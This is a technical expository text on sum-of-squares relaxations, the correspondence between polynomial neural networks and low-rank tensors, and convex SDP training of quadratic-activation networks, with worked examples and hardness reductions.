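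One builds the pseudo-expectation by multiplying equations together and keeping the consequences that involve few variables. Each consequence fixes the pseudo-expectation of some product at +1 or −1, and every other product gets 0. Because the triples are random, any small collection of equations contains many variables that appear only once and cannot cancel, so a contradiction emerges only after combining a number of equations proportional to v. Gaussian elimination, applied to the exponents, finds the contradiction quickly. A high lower bound on the level required therefore shows a limit of the Lasserre hierarchy, but does not by itself show that the problem is hard.

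### The size of the numbers

The time needed to solve the relaxation of order t depends on how many digits the solution has, as well as on the size of the relaxation's matrices. A certificate of low degree may have enormous coefficients, so a running time polynomial in the size of the matrices is not guaranteed, even when the constraints keep every variable between −1 and 1. Ryan O'Donnell warned of this in 2017, when it was common to say that such a running time was always possible.

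Even a certificate of degree two can require enormous numbers. Suppose the constraints are x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on up to xᵥ = xᵥ₋₁², followed by xᵥ² = 0. The only solution is zero, so x₁ ≥ −1/4 holds, and repeatedly completing the square produces a degree-two certificate, which writes x₁ + 1/4 as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. The point x₁ = −1/2, x₂ = 1/4, x₃ = 1/16 and so on satisfies every constraint except the last, where xᵥ² is 2^(−2ᵛ) instead of 0. At this point x₁ + 1/4 equals −1/4 and the squares are non-negative, so in any certificate the term with the last constraint must supply the negative value. Its multiplier must therefore have size at least 2^(2ᵛ − 2), a number with more than a billion binary digits when there are 30 variables.

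Raghavendra and Weitz showed, also in 2017, that the difficulty does not arise for Max-Cut and many other combinatorial problems, which have certificates of reasonable size.

### Sparse relaxations

Many large problems have correlative sparsity, meaning that the variables fall into overlapping groups, and each constraint and each term of the objective involves variables from a single group. The relaxation can then use a separate moment matrix for each group and require neighbouring matrices to agree on the moments they share. Suppose 100 variables form a chain in which each term links three consecutive variables. At order 2, the full moment matrix has 5,151 rows, while the sparse version has 98 matrices with 10 rows each.

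The groups must fit together in a tree-like way (the running intersection property) to preserve convergence. Under this condition, *Convergence rates for sums-of-squares hierarchies with correlative sparsity* (Korda, Magron and Rios-Zertuche, 2023) proves rates that depend on the size of the groups. For the cube, the error is at most of order 1/t^(2/(s + 3)), where s is the size of the largest group. The exponent is much smaller than in the dense case, but each increase in t requires far less additional computation.

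Other variants use symmetry or the pattern of monomials that occur in the problem. Đurašinović and colleagues instead stay at a low order, use the pseudo-moments already computed to guess where the minimisers lie, and add constraints that confine the search to that region. On some quadratic problems, this made the low-order bound exact with a fraction of the computation needed for the next order. However, the added constraints are heuristic and can cut off the true minimisers, except in special cases where a proof rules this out.

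Correlative sparsity helps little with the squared loss of a shallow polynomial network, because squaring the output multiplies each neuron's weights by those of every other neuron. With ten inputs, ten neurons and a quadratic activation, all 110 weights belong to one group.

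## Why is a polynomial network the same thing as a low-rank tensor?

Applying the Lasserre hierarchy directly to the weights of a network with ten inputs and ten quadratic neurons requires order at least 3, and at order 3 the moment matrix has 234,136 rows. With σ(z) = z², the network computes a quadratic form in ten variables, which has only 55 coefficients. Working with these coefficients instead of the weights makes the problem far smaller. For an activation of degree k, the coefficients form a tensor, an array with k indices, whose rank is at most the number of neurons.

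### One tensor for the whole network

Take a single neuron with σ(z) = zᵏ. For k = 2, multiplying out (uᵀx)² gives the sum of uₐu_b · xₐx_b over all pairs of inputs a and b. For k = 3 the sum runs over triples, and so on. Write u^⊗k for the array with k indices whose entries are the products of k entries of u, and write ⟨S, T⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two arrays. Then (uᵀx)ᵏ = ⟨u^⊗k, x^⊗k⟩. Adding up the neurons gives

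f(x) = ⟨T, x^⊗k⟩, where T = α₁u₁^⊗k + … + αₘuₘ^⊗k.

For example, the neuron (x₁ + 2x₂)³ equals x₁³ + 6x₁²x₂ + 12x₁x₂² + 8x₂³. Its tensor has the entry 1 at (1,1,1); 2 at (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1); 4 at (1,2,2), (2,1,2) and (2,2,1); and 8 at (2,2,2). Reordering the indices doesn't change the entry, so the tensor is symmetric.

T is a weighted sum of m such powers, so its rank is at most m. Conversely, any symmetric tensor of rank at most m can be written as such a sum, and the vectors and weights in that sum are the weights of a network with m neurons. The functions that m neurons can compute therefore correspond one-to-one to the symmetric tensors of rank at most m.

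This is a lift in which each new variable stands for a sum, over all neurons, of products of weights. The number of new variables depends on d and k but not on m, and the m! ways of numbering the neurons all give the same T. The squared error on each example is (⟨T, xᵢ^⊗k⟩ − yᵢ)², which is convex in T, so the only non-convex part left in the training problem is the limit on the rank of T.

### Biases and lower-degree terms

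A bias b inside a neuron is the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, since uᵀx + b is the inner product of (u, b) with (x, 1). Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, use this device, called homogenization, to extend results about networks without biases to networks with biases.

The extra input also takes care of activations with lower-degree terms, because any polynomial of degree k in one variable is a weighted sum of at most k powers of the form (az + b)ᵏ. The ReLU approximation that Bartan and Pilanci use is a short example:

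0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47 ≈ 0.09(z + 2.78)² − 0.22.

In a network of m such neurons, the constants add up to a single constant, so the network corresponds to a symmetric matrix with d + 1 rows and rank at most m + 1. For a general activation of degree k, the tensor has k indices, each taking d + 1 values, and its rank is at most km.

This bound on the rank doesn't use the fact that the k powers from one neuron all share the same u. To keep this structure, one can use a separate tensor for each degree r, equal to the activation's coefficient of zʳ times (α₁u₁^⊗r + … + αₘuₘ^⊗r). The same weights must then produce all of these tensors.

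### What m neurons can represent

How much the limit on the rank restricts a network depends on the network's width. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna et al., 2025) distinguishes three regimes for the activation zᵏ. Narrow networks can represent only a low-dimensional set of polynomials with zero volume, so a polynomial with random coefficients lies outside it with probability one. At intermediate widths, the set is "thick", meaning it has positive volume, but it still excludes some polynomials. In wide networks, the set is "filling", meaning it contains every polynomial whose terms all have degree k.

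We can estimate where the thick regime begins by counting parameters. Each neuron has d + 1 weights, but rescaling uⱼ and compensating with αⱼ doesn't change the network, so each neuron has only d free parameters. There are "d + k − 1 choose k" coefficients to match, so the set can have volume only if md is at least that large. Alexander and Hirschowitz proved in 1995 that for k ≥ 3 this condition is also sufficient, with four exceptions. The smallest thick width is therefore the number of coefficients divided by d, rounded up, plus one more neuron in the exceptional cases: degree 4 with three, four or five inputs, and degree 3 with five inputs. The table gives the smallest thick width, with the exceptions starred.

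| Inputs d | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6* | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 10* | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 8* | 15* | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 72 | 201 |

In the first exception of degree 4, five neurons with three inputs can't represent most polynomials, even though they have 15 effective parameters and the polynomials have 15 coefficients. Small changes to the weights can move the function in every direction only if no non-zero polynomial of degree 4 has zero gradient at all the weight vectors. For five weight vectors in three dimensions, such a polynomial always exists. A quadratic form q in three variables has six coefficients, and making it vanish at five vectors imposes five linear equations, so there is a non-zero solution. Its square q² has degree 4, and the gradient of q² is 2q∇q, which is zero wherever q is. So for any choice of the five weight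 vectors, there is a direction in which small changes to the weights can't move the function. The same argument rules out nine neurons with four inputs and fourteen neurons with five inputs.

Degree two is an exception to the formula, which would give about d/2 neurons. Almost every quadratic form in d variables has a matrix of rank d, so a network needs d neurons to be thick. No d-by-d matrix has a higher rank, so d neurons are also enough to represent every quadratic form.

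For k ≥ 3, the thick and filling widths can differ. The filling width is at most twice the thick width, but its exact value is unknown in general. With two inputs, the filling width is k, so for cubic activations width two is thick and width three is filling. If the weight vectors are not parallel and the output weights are not zero, the function α₁(u₁ᵀx)³ + α₂(u₂ᵀx)³ vanishes on exactly one line through the origin, because a real number has exactly one real cube root. The cubic x₁³ − 3x₁x₂² and every cubic form sufficiently close to it vanish on three lines, so no two-neuron network can represent them.

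(Complex weights would remove this obstacle, since x₁³ − 3x₁x₂² is half of (x₁ + ix₂)³ plus half of (x₁ − ix₂)³. The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem concerns complex numbers. For real weights it gives only the width at which the functions begin to occupy volume.)

### Does the function determine the weights?

For quadratic activations, it does not. The function 2x₁x₂ needs two neurons, and for any non-zero number s

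2x₁x₂ = ½(sx₁ + x₂/s)² − ½(sx₁ − x₂/s)².

At s = 1 the weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. At s = 10 they are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which are almost parallel. The network computes the same function in both cases. In the earlier example of x₁² + x₂², one could only rotate the weight vectors. Here the output weights have opposite signs, and the weight vectors can become arbitrarily long. For m quadratic neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, the choices of weights that give the same function form a family of dimension m(m − 1)/2, or 45 for ten neurons, not counting reordering and rescaling.

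Now compare x₁³ + x₂³. Suppose two other cubic neurons computed the same function, α(aᵀx)³ + β(bᵀx)³. The vectors a and b cannot be parallel, because one neuron would then suffice. Differentiating both sides with respect to x₁ and dividing by 3 gives

x₁² = αa₁(aᵀx)² + βb₁(bᵀx)².

The left side is a rank-one matrix. If both coefficients on the right were non-zero, the right side would have rank two. So one of them is zero, and x₁ is proportional to aᵀx or bᵀx. Differentiating with respect to x₂ shows the same for x₂. The other network therefore has the same two neurons as the original, up to order and scaling.

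A tensor with three indices is a stack of matrices, one for each value of the last index, and a single set of weight vectors has to factor all of them. As Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) explain in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, a matrix has many factorisations, but the decomposition of a tensor with three or more indices is unique under mild conditions. A quadratic network with several outputs can also have unique weights, because each output supplies another matrix built from the same weight vectors. Usevich and colleagues give the example of a network with three inputs, two quadratic neurons and two outputs, whose weights are unique up to order and scaling if the two weight vectors are linearly independent and the 2-by-2 matrix of output weights is invertible.

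For a single output and k ≥ 3, Arjevani and colleagues use results from algebraic geometry to state that the function determines generic weights (all but a set of measure zero) up to order and scaling when the width is below the smallest thick width. There are only three exceptions: nine neurons of degree 6 with three inputs, eight of degree 4 with four inputs, and nine of degree 3 with six inputs. With ten inputs and cubic activations, the result covers networks of up to 21 neurons, more than twice the number of inputs.

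A result about generic weights may not hold for a particular network. Usevich and colleagues use a classical theorem of Kruskal to prove uniqueness under a condition that can be checked for a given network. Suppose no output weight is zero and any q of the weight vectors are linearly independent, for some q ≥ 2. Then the weights of a network with m neurons and activation degree k are unique if k(q − 1) ≥ 2m − 1. With ten inputs, q is at most 10, so for cubic activations the condition can guarantee uniqueness for up to 14 neurons.

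Both results assume that the network has the fewest neurons that can compute the function. If m neurons can compute a function, there are infinitely many ways to compute it with m + 1. The simplest is to give the extra neuron an output weight of zero and any weight vector.

Lower-degree terms in the activation can remove the freedom to rescale. With σ(z) = z³ + z², multiplying u by c multiplies one term by c³ and the other by c², and no single change to the output weight undoes both. But such terms don't make the weights unique in degree two. With σ(z) = z² + z, two inputs and two neurons, there are six weights and the output polynomial has only five coefficients, so a continuous family of weights still produces the same typical function.

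For much higher degrees, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* that the function of a shallow network without biases determines its weights up to the order of the neurons. This holds for almost every polynomial activation with σ(0) = 0 and degree at least 8m², where m is the number of neurons. The only exceptions are networks in which a neuron contributes nothing or two neurons have the same weight vector. The result is stronger than a generic one because it lists the exceptions, but it requires degree 800 for ten neurons. A follow-up, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026), extends the conclusion to deep networks without biases that use one activation throughout.

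### A best network may not exist

Low-rank tensors differ from low-rank matrices in another way that affects training. Consider the target x₁²x₂. It vanishes on two lines, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so by the argument above it isn't a network of two cubic neurons. Three neurons are enough:

x₁²x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₂³]/6.

Yet two neurons can come as close as one likes. For any τ > 0,

(τ/3)(x₁ + x₂/τ)³ − (τ/3)x₁³ = x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂²/τ + x₂³/(3τ²).

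At τ = 100 the output weights are about 33 and −33, and the largest unwanted term is 0.01x₁x₂². As τ grows, the error tends to zero while the output weights tend to infinity and the two weight vectors become parallel. With enough data to determine all the coefficients, a two-neuron network can make the loss arbitrarily small but never zero, so the training problem has no solution.

The gap between the two widths can be much larger. Comon, Golub and colleagues show in *Symmetric tensors and symmetric tensor rank* (2008) that representing x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂ exactly takes k neurons of degree k, although two can approximate it arbitrarily well in the same way.

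Targets like x₁²x₂ are rare, since almost any small change to the coefficients removes the repeated factor. But there is also an entire region of targets that two neurons cannot approximate and for which no best two-neuron network exists. It consists of the cubic forms in two variables that vanish on three lines, such as x₁³ − 3x₁x₂². Within the set of two-neuron networks and their limits, the closest function to such a target must lie on the boundary. Every non-zero function on the boundary is either the cube of a linear function or, like x₁²x₂, the product of a squared linear function and a different one. The closest function cannot be a cube or zero, because adding a second neuron with a suitably small output weight would then reduce the error. So it has the form of x₁²x₂ and is not a two-neuron network.

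De Silva and Lim show in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that, for tensors that need not be symmetric, a best low-rank approximation can fail to exist whenever there are three or more indices, however the error is measured. For tensors with three indices, the set of targets with no best rank-two approximation has positive volume. When a sequence of low-rank tensors approaches a tensor of higher rank, some of the rank-one terms in their decompositions must diverge. Best approximations always exist for matrices and for rank-one approximation of any tensor.

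Restricting the weights to a closed, bounded set guarantees that a minimum exists, because the loss is continuous. The convergence theorem for the Lasserre hierarchy already requires such a bound. For targets like x₁²x₂, however, enlarging the bound always gives a slightly better network with larger weights.

### Why not fit the coefficients directly?

Because f(x) = ⟨T, x^⊗k⟩ is linear in T, a much simpler way to train is to compute every monomial of degree k for each input and fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. This problem is convex, and for fixed k its size is polynomial in d. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) calls this a linearization trick and uses it to show that polynomial networks of constant depth are learnable in polynomial time. If the network's width is at least the filling width, the network and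 the regression can represent exactly the same functions.

For narrower networks, regression discards the information that T has low rank. With 100 inputs, this is a lot of information:

| Degree k | Coefficients | Neurons needed for almost every polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 100 |
| 3 | 171,700 | at least 1,717 |
| 4 | 4,421,275 | at least 44,213 |

Regression needs as many examples as there are coefficients. With fewer, some non-zero polynomial of degree k is zero on all the inputs, and adding any multiple of it to a solution changes the predictions elsewhere without changing the training error. A network of ten neurons has at most 1,000 effective weights whatever the degree, so in principle it could need far fewer examples. This count doesn't show that a fast algorithm can find the network from so little data.

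Polynomial kernels avoid computing the monomials explicitly, and they can learn from few examples if the target separates the data by a wide margin in the space of monomials. Livni and colleagues point out that assuming such a margin is very different from assuming that a good network with few neurons exists.

They also gave an early method that does use the small number of neurons. For quadratic activations, it starts with the best linear function plus a constant and adds one neuron at a time. Each new neuron's weight vector is the leading eigenvector of a d-by-d matrix, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ weighted by the derivative of the loss on each example. The method then refits all the output weights. For a convex loss whose slope changes at a rate of at most β, after more than 2βm²/ε steps the average loss is within ε of that of the best m-neuron network with unit weight vectors and output weights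 between −1 and 1.

The number of neurons in this guarantee does not depend on d, but it can be large. For the squared error (β = 2), m = 10 and ε = 0.1, it is about 4,000, whereas any quadratic form in 100 inputs needs at most 100 neurons. However, in an experiment on detecting pedestrians in image patches, with 100,000 training examples, a network of only 40 neurons built this way had a slightly lower test error than one of the same size trained by stochastic gradient descent, and it trained much faster.

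Livni and colleagues extended the method to degree three, with neurons that multiply up to three different linear functions of the input. The best new neuron then comes from the best rank-one approximation of a tensor rather than from an eigenvector. That approximation is hard to find in general, so they used an approximate solution whose guarantee worsens as d grows. As a result, the number of steps in their theorem is proportional to d.

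Regression also doesn't reveal the neurons, so it can be at most the first stage of recovering a teacher. With ten inputs and a cubic teacher, 220 noiseless examples in general position determine T, and if the teacher has at most 21 neurons with generic weights, T determines them, but finding them still requires decomposing T. The fit can benefit from low rank only if the training problem constrains or penalises the rank of T, and rank is not a convex function. The usual convex substitute is the nuclear norm, the smallest total weight needed to write T as a weighted sum of unit rank-one terms. For matrices, an SDP can compute it.

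## Why can degree-two networks be trained to the global optimum?

Bartan and Pilanci showed in 2021 that two matrices with 11 rows each are enough to find the global optimum for a network with ten inputs and ten quadratic neurons, whereas the Lasserre hierarchy needs a matrix with more than 234,000 rows. Their theorem holds for every dataset and every degree-two activation, but it requires a particular penalty on the weights and a sufficiently wide network.

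### The training problem and its SDP

Let the activation be σ(z) = az² + bz + c. The problem is to choose hidden weight vectors uⱼ of length 1 and output weights αⱼ that minimise

loss + β(|α₁| + … + |αₘ|).

The loss can be any convex function of the network's N predictions, such as the sum of squared errors, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

Lifting each neuron separately fails because αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ is not positive semidefinite when αⱼ is negative. Bartan and Pilanci instead use one matrix for all the neurons with positive output weights and another for all those with negative ones. The first is the sum of αⱼ(uⱼ, 1)(uⱼ, 1)ᵀ over the positive neurons:

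```
Z = [ Z₁    Z₂ ]
    [ Z₂ᵀ   Z₄ ]
```

Here Z₁ is the sum of the matrices αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, Z₂ is the sum of the vectors αⱼuⱼ, and the single number Z₄ is the sum of the αⱼ. The second matrix, Z′, has the same form, with |αⱼ| in place of αⱼ. The network's output on an input x is then linear in the two matrices:

a·xᵀ(Z₁ − Z₁′)x + b·xᵀ(Z₂ − Z₂′) + c(Z₄ − Z₄′).

The penalty is β(Z₄ + Z₄′), which is also linear. Because each uⱼ has length 1, the trace of Z₁ (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals Z₄, and likewise for Z′. The SDP keeps these two trace equations and the condition that Z and Z′ are positive semidefinite, and drops the requirement that they come from a network with m neurons. (For the squared error, an extra variable that bounds the loss makes the objective linear.)

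Every network gives a feasible pair of matrices with the same objective value, so the SDP's optimum is a lower bound for networks of any width. The theorem states that the relaxation is exact if

m ≥ m* = rank Z + rank Z′

for an optimal pair Z, Z′. Each rank is at most d + 1, so 2(d + 1) neurons are always enough, or 22 for ten inputs.

For a degree-two network, a matrix of rank r corresponds to r neurons, so a network with at least r neurons can represent it without rounding. Max-Cut needs rounding when the optimal matrix has rank two or more, because such a matrix does not correspond to a single cut.

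With the square activation, requiring hidden weight vectors to have length 1 does not restrict the network, because rescaling αⱼ can compensate for any change of length. With other activations, it restricts the network slightly. Since Z₄ equals the trace of Z₁, the constant term of the network's polynomial must equal c/a times the sum of the coefficients of x₁², …, x_d². The other coefficients can take any values. Adding a trainable constant to the output would remove the restriction and keep the problem convex.

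### Proving that no network does better

Bartan and Pilanci first derived the SDP through duality. Their revised version, published in *Mathematical Programming* in 2025, also includes a shorter, direct derivation. The dual derivation is still useful because it gives a way to certify that a trained network is close to optimal.

Take the squared error, and choose any list v of N numbers, one for each example. Define

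h(u) = v₁σ(x₁ᵀu) + … + v_Nσ(x_Nᵀu),

and suppose that h(u) lies between −β and β for every vector u of length 1. Then no network, however wide, has an objective value below vᵀy − ‖v‖²/4. The proof takes two steps:

- If the network predicts ŷᵢ on example i, then (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ≥ vᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) − vᵢ²/4, because the difference between the two sides is the square of ŷᵢ − yᵢ + vᵢ/2. Adding up the examples shows that the loss is at least vᵀy − vᵀŷ − ‖v‖²/4.
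- The term vᵀŷ equals α₁h(u₁) + … + αₘh(uₘ), which is at most β(|α₁| + … + |αₘ|). The penalty therefore makes up for whatever this term subtracts.

The best such bound comes from maximising vᵀy − ‖v‖²/4 over v. The condition on h is really infinitely many constraints, two for each unit vector u. But once v is fixed, h is a quadratic function of u, which we can write as h(u) = uᵀQu + qᵀu + r. A classical result called the S-procedure states that h(u) ≤ β for every unit vector u exactly when some number λ makes this matrix positive semidefinite:

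```
[ λI − Q     −q/2      ]
[ −qᵀ/2      β − r − λ ]
```

If the matrix is positive semidefinite, then h(u) ≤ β on the unit sphere. To see this, multiply the matrix by the vector (u, 1) on both sides. The result, β − h(u) + λ(‖u‖² − 1), is non-negative, and its λ term vanishes when ‖u‖ = 1. The converse is harder to prove and depends on there being only one quadratic constraint, ‖u‖² = 1. The matrix lift was exact for the disc problem for the same reason. If the activation has degree three, h is a cubic and the S-procedure no longer applies.

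A second matrix constraint of the same kind expresses −h(u) ≤ β. Maximising the bound over v is now an SDP, whose dual is the SDP for Z and Z′. Z and Z′ are the multipliers of the two matrix constraints, and the trace equations arise because λ can be chosen freely.

### From the matrices back to neurons

To show that the bound is attainable, Bartan and Pilanci turn any feasible pair of matrices into a network with the same objective value. They call the procedure neural decomposition.

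The task is to write Z as a sum of r matrices ppᵀ, where r is the rank of Z and every p is a multiple of some (u, 1) with u of length 1. Split p into its first d entries w and its last entry e, and define its gap as g(p) = ‖w‖² − e². If the gap is zero, then ppᵀ = e²(u, 1)(u, 1)ᵀ with u = w/e, so p represents a neuron with weight vector u and output weight e². An eigenvalue decomposition also writes Z as a sum of r matrices ppᵀ, but the gaps of its vectors are usually not zero. The trace equation ensures only that the gaps add up to zero. The algorithm removes them in pairs:

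1. Compute the eigenvectors of Z and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that Z = p₁p₁ᵀ + … + pᵣpᵣᵀ.
2. Set aside any vector whose gap is zero, since it is already a neuron. If any vectors remain, pick two, p and q, whose gaps have opposite signs. Such a pair exists because the gaps add up to zero.
3. Find a number t for which p + tq has gap zero. If q splits into w′ and e′, then g(p + tq) = g(p) + 2t(wᵀw′ − ee′) + t²g(q). The first and last coefficients have opposite signs, so this quadratic in t has a real root.
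4. Replace p and q with (p + tq)/√(1 + t²) and (q − tp)/√(1 + t²). This is a rotation of the pair, so Z does not change. The first new vector is a neuron, and the second goes back to step 2 with the rest.

(Both versions of the paper misprint the middle coefficient in step 3 as 2t(wᵀw′ + ee′).)

For example, suppose d = 2 and Z is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 2. The trace of Z₁ and Z₄ are both 2. Step 1 gives the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2), with gaps 1, 1 and −2, so none of them represents a neuron. Combining the first and third with t = 1/√2 gives a multiple of (1, 0, 1), which represents a neuron with weight vector (1, 0) and output weight 2/3. The vector left over is (−1, 0, 2)/√3, with gap −1. Combining it with (0, 1, 0) gives the other two neurons, with weight vectors (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866) and output weight 2/3 each.

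The three weight vectors are 120 degrees apart. Z represents the polynomial a(x₁² + x₂²) + 2c, which has no linear term. Each neuron contributes a linear term when b is not zero, but the three terms cancel because the arrangement is symmetric. The output weights add up to 2, which equals Z₄, so the penalty is unchanged.

Applying the procedure to Z′ gives the neurons with negative output weights. The whole extraction takes on the order of d³ operations, mostly for the initial eigenvalue computation. Solving the SDP takes longer. Bartan and Pilanci describe its running time as polynomial in the "real number model", which counts arithmetic operations and ignores how many digits the numbers need.

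### The square activation and the nuclear norm

With σ(z) = z², only the difference T = Z₁ − Z₁′ affects the predictions. This is the matrix of the quadratic form that the network computes, and the problem becomes to minimise

loss(x₁ᵀTx₁, …, x_NᵀTx_N) + β‖T‖∗

over all symmetric d-by-d matrices T. Here ‖T‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the smallest total weight |α₁| + |α₂| + … with which T can be written as a sum of terms αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ with unit vectors uⱼ. For a symmetric matrix it equals the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

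The eigenvalue decomposition achieves this total, since its coefficients are the eigenvalues and its vectors are unit eigenvectors. No other decomposition has a smaller total. To prove this, let S be the matrix obtained from T by replacing every positive eigenvalue with 1 and every negative one with −1, keeping the eigenvectors the same. Multiplying matching entries of S and T and adding the products gives the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of T. For any decomposition of T, the same sum equals α₁u₁ᵀSu₁ + α₂u₂ᵀSu₂ + …, and each uⱼᵀSuⱼ lies between −1 and 1. The sum of the absolute eigenvalues is therefore at most |α₁| + |α₂| + ….

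Extraction is now simpler. The eigenvectors of T are the hidden weight vectors, the non-zero eigenvalues are the output weights, and m* is the rank of T, which is at most d.

The matrix of 2x₁x₂ has 0s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and its nuclear norm is 2. For networks that compute this function with weight vectors (s, 1/s) and (s, −1/s), rescaling the vectors to length 1 turns the output weights into ±½(s² + 1/s²), so the penalty is β(s² + 1/s²). The penalty is 100.01β at s = 10 and reaches its minimum of 2β at s = 1, where the two weight vectors are perpendicular. Minimizing the penalty therefore rules out the networks with long, nearly parallel weight vectors. It does not always determine the neurons, since for x₁² + x₂² every perpendicular pair of unit vectors gives the same penalty of 2β.

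### Which penalties are tractable

Practitioners rarely fix the length of the weight vectors. The usual penalty is weight decay, β times the sum of all squared weights in both layers. For the square activation, penalties can be compared using a neuron's strength, γ = α‖u‖², which determines its output once the direction of u is fixed. Training can shift size between α and u without changing γ. If the penalty on a neuron is |α|ᵖ + ‖u‖ᵖ, the smallest possible penalty for a given γ is therefore about 1.89·|γ|^(p/3).

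For p = 3 the cost is proportional to |γ|, so penalising the cubes of the weights is equivalent to Bartan and Pilanci's original penalty, apart from a constant. For p = 2, ordinary weight decay, the cost is proportional to |γ|^(2/3). Dividing a total strength of 1 equally between two neurons raises the sum of |γ|^(2/3) from 1 to about 1.26, whereas the sum of |γ| stays at 1. Weight decay therefore makes it worth using as few neurons as possible, and finding the fewest can be a hard combinatorial problem. (For ReLU, multiplying u by a positive number multiplies the neuron's output by the same number, and the matching power is p = 2, so ordinary weight decay does not cause this difficulty.)

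| Penalty for each neuron (square activation) | Cost in terms of strength | Global optimum |
|---|---|---|
| \|α\|, with ‖u‖ = 1 | \|γ\| | SDP, if m ≥ m* |
| \|α\|³ + ‖u‖³ | proportional to \|γ\| | SDP, if m ≥ m* |
| α² + ‖u‖² (weight decay) | proportional to \|γ\|^(2/3) | NP-hard |
| ‖u‖², with α fixed at 1 or −1 | \|γ\| | SDP, if there are at least d neurons of each sign |

Bartan and Pilanci prove the hardness result by a reduction from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of integers add up to a given target. For the integers 2, 3 and 7 and the target 9, the dataset has four examples with three inputs each. The first three examples are the unit vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each labelled 1/3. The fourth is √3·(2, 3, 7), labelled (2·9 − 12)² = 36, where 12 is the sum of the integers.

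As β tends to zero, the task becomes finding the exact fit with the smallest penalty. Adding up the first three examples shows that the strengths of the neurons in an exact fit sum to 1. Under weight decay, a single neuron of strength 1 has a smaller penalty than any combination of several, so the optimum is a one-neuron network if one fits the data. The first three examples force the entries of its unit weight vector to be ±1/√3, and its output on the fourth example is (±2 ± 3 ± 7)². With the signs +, − and +, this is (2 − 3 + 7)² = 36, as required, and the integers with plus signs, 2 and 7, add up to 9.

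If the target is 8, the fourth label is 16. No choice of signs makes the sum 4 or −4, so every exact fit needs at least two neurons and has a larger penalty. An algorithm that always found the optimum under weight decay would therefore solve subset sum. The theorem holds for every width m.

This is a worst-case result, and subset sum is hard only when the integers are very large. The limit of small β is less restrictive than it may seem, because with squared error, multiplying all the labels by L has the same effect as dividing β by L^(4/3). Large labels at any fixed β therefore give the same problem as small β.

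Weight decay becomes tractable again if the output weights are not trained. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks with at least d square-activation neurons, shifted so that the activation averages zero, whose output weights all equal the same positive constant. With output weights of 1, the matrix of the quadratic form is T = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₘuₘᵀ, which can be any positive semidefinite matrix. The sum of the squared weights is the trace of T, which is linear in T. If the network instead has at least d output weights fixed at 1 and at least d fixed at −1, T can be any symmetric matrix and weight decay becomes its nuclear norm. Fixing these output weights doesn't limit what the network can compute, because rescaling a neuron's hidden weights has the same effect as changing the size of its output weight. The NP-hard problem differs only in that the output weights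 αⱼ are also trained and their squares are added to the penalty.

### What the penalty adds to regression

Without a penalty, ordinary regression is enough to train a network with square activation and m ≥ d. It finds the best quadratic form, and the eigenvectors of that form's matrix give the neurons. An SDP is needed when the objective includes the nuclear norm, which is useful mainly because it can exploit low rank when examples are scarce.

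Erba and colleagues calculated the size of this advantage for Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a random teacher network, in the limit of large d. Regression needs about 0.5d² examples. If the teacher has d/5 neurons with positive output weights, about 0.34d² examples are enough to make its function the only exact fit with a positive semidefinite T. With 100 inputs and 20 teacher neurons, that is roughly 3,400 examples instead of 5,050. Choosing the exact fit with the smallest trace reduces the number further. When the teacher's width is a very small fraction of d, their formula for the test error reaches zero at about three examples per teacher weight.

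These formulas describe the limit, but experiments at moderate sizes agree with them. With noisy labels, the solutions a general-purpose convex solver found at d = 50 and d = 100 had almost exactly the predicted test error.

### Networks narrower than the critical width

If a network has fewer than m* neurons, the SDP still gives a lower bound on its objective, but the extracted solution needs more neurons than the network has. The introductions to both versions of the paper describe the global optimum as achievable for any number of neurons m, but the theorem requires m ≥ m*.

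Solving the SDP on the subset sum dataset does not settle the subset sum question. When the target is 8, no single neuron fits the four examples, but two neurons do. One has strength 3/8 and signs +, −, +, and the other has strength 5/8 and signs +, +, −. On the fourth example they give (3/8)·36 + (5/8)·4 = 16. Their strengths add up to 1, so their absolute-value penalty is no larger than a single neuron's would be. When the target is 9, a one-neuron solution exists, but other combinations of two neurons fit with the same penalty, so the SDP's objective does not favor the rank-one matrix.

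Fitting one square-activation neuron with output weight 1 means finding a vector u with (xᵢᵀu)² = yᵢ for every example. This is the phase retrieval problem, named for imaging, where detectors record the intensity of light but not its phase. *Phase retrieval from very few measurements* (Fickus, Mixon and colleagues, 2013) proves that the problem is NP-hard in general, also by a reduction from subset sum, using d + 1 measurements.

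Some sets of inputs make the problem easy. Suppose the 2d − 1 inputs are the d standard unit vectors and the sums of the first unit vector with each of the others. The first d labels are the squares of the entries of u. The label of the sum of unit vectors 1 and k is (u₁ + uₖ)², which shows whether u₁ and uₖ have the same sign. If u₁ is not zero, the labels determine u up to an overall sign. Fickus and colleagues left open how few measurements per unknown a fast algorithm needs when the inputs can be chosen. Bartan and Pilanci's theorem holds for every dataset, so an extension to m = 1 would have to cover the hard cases too.

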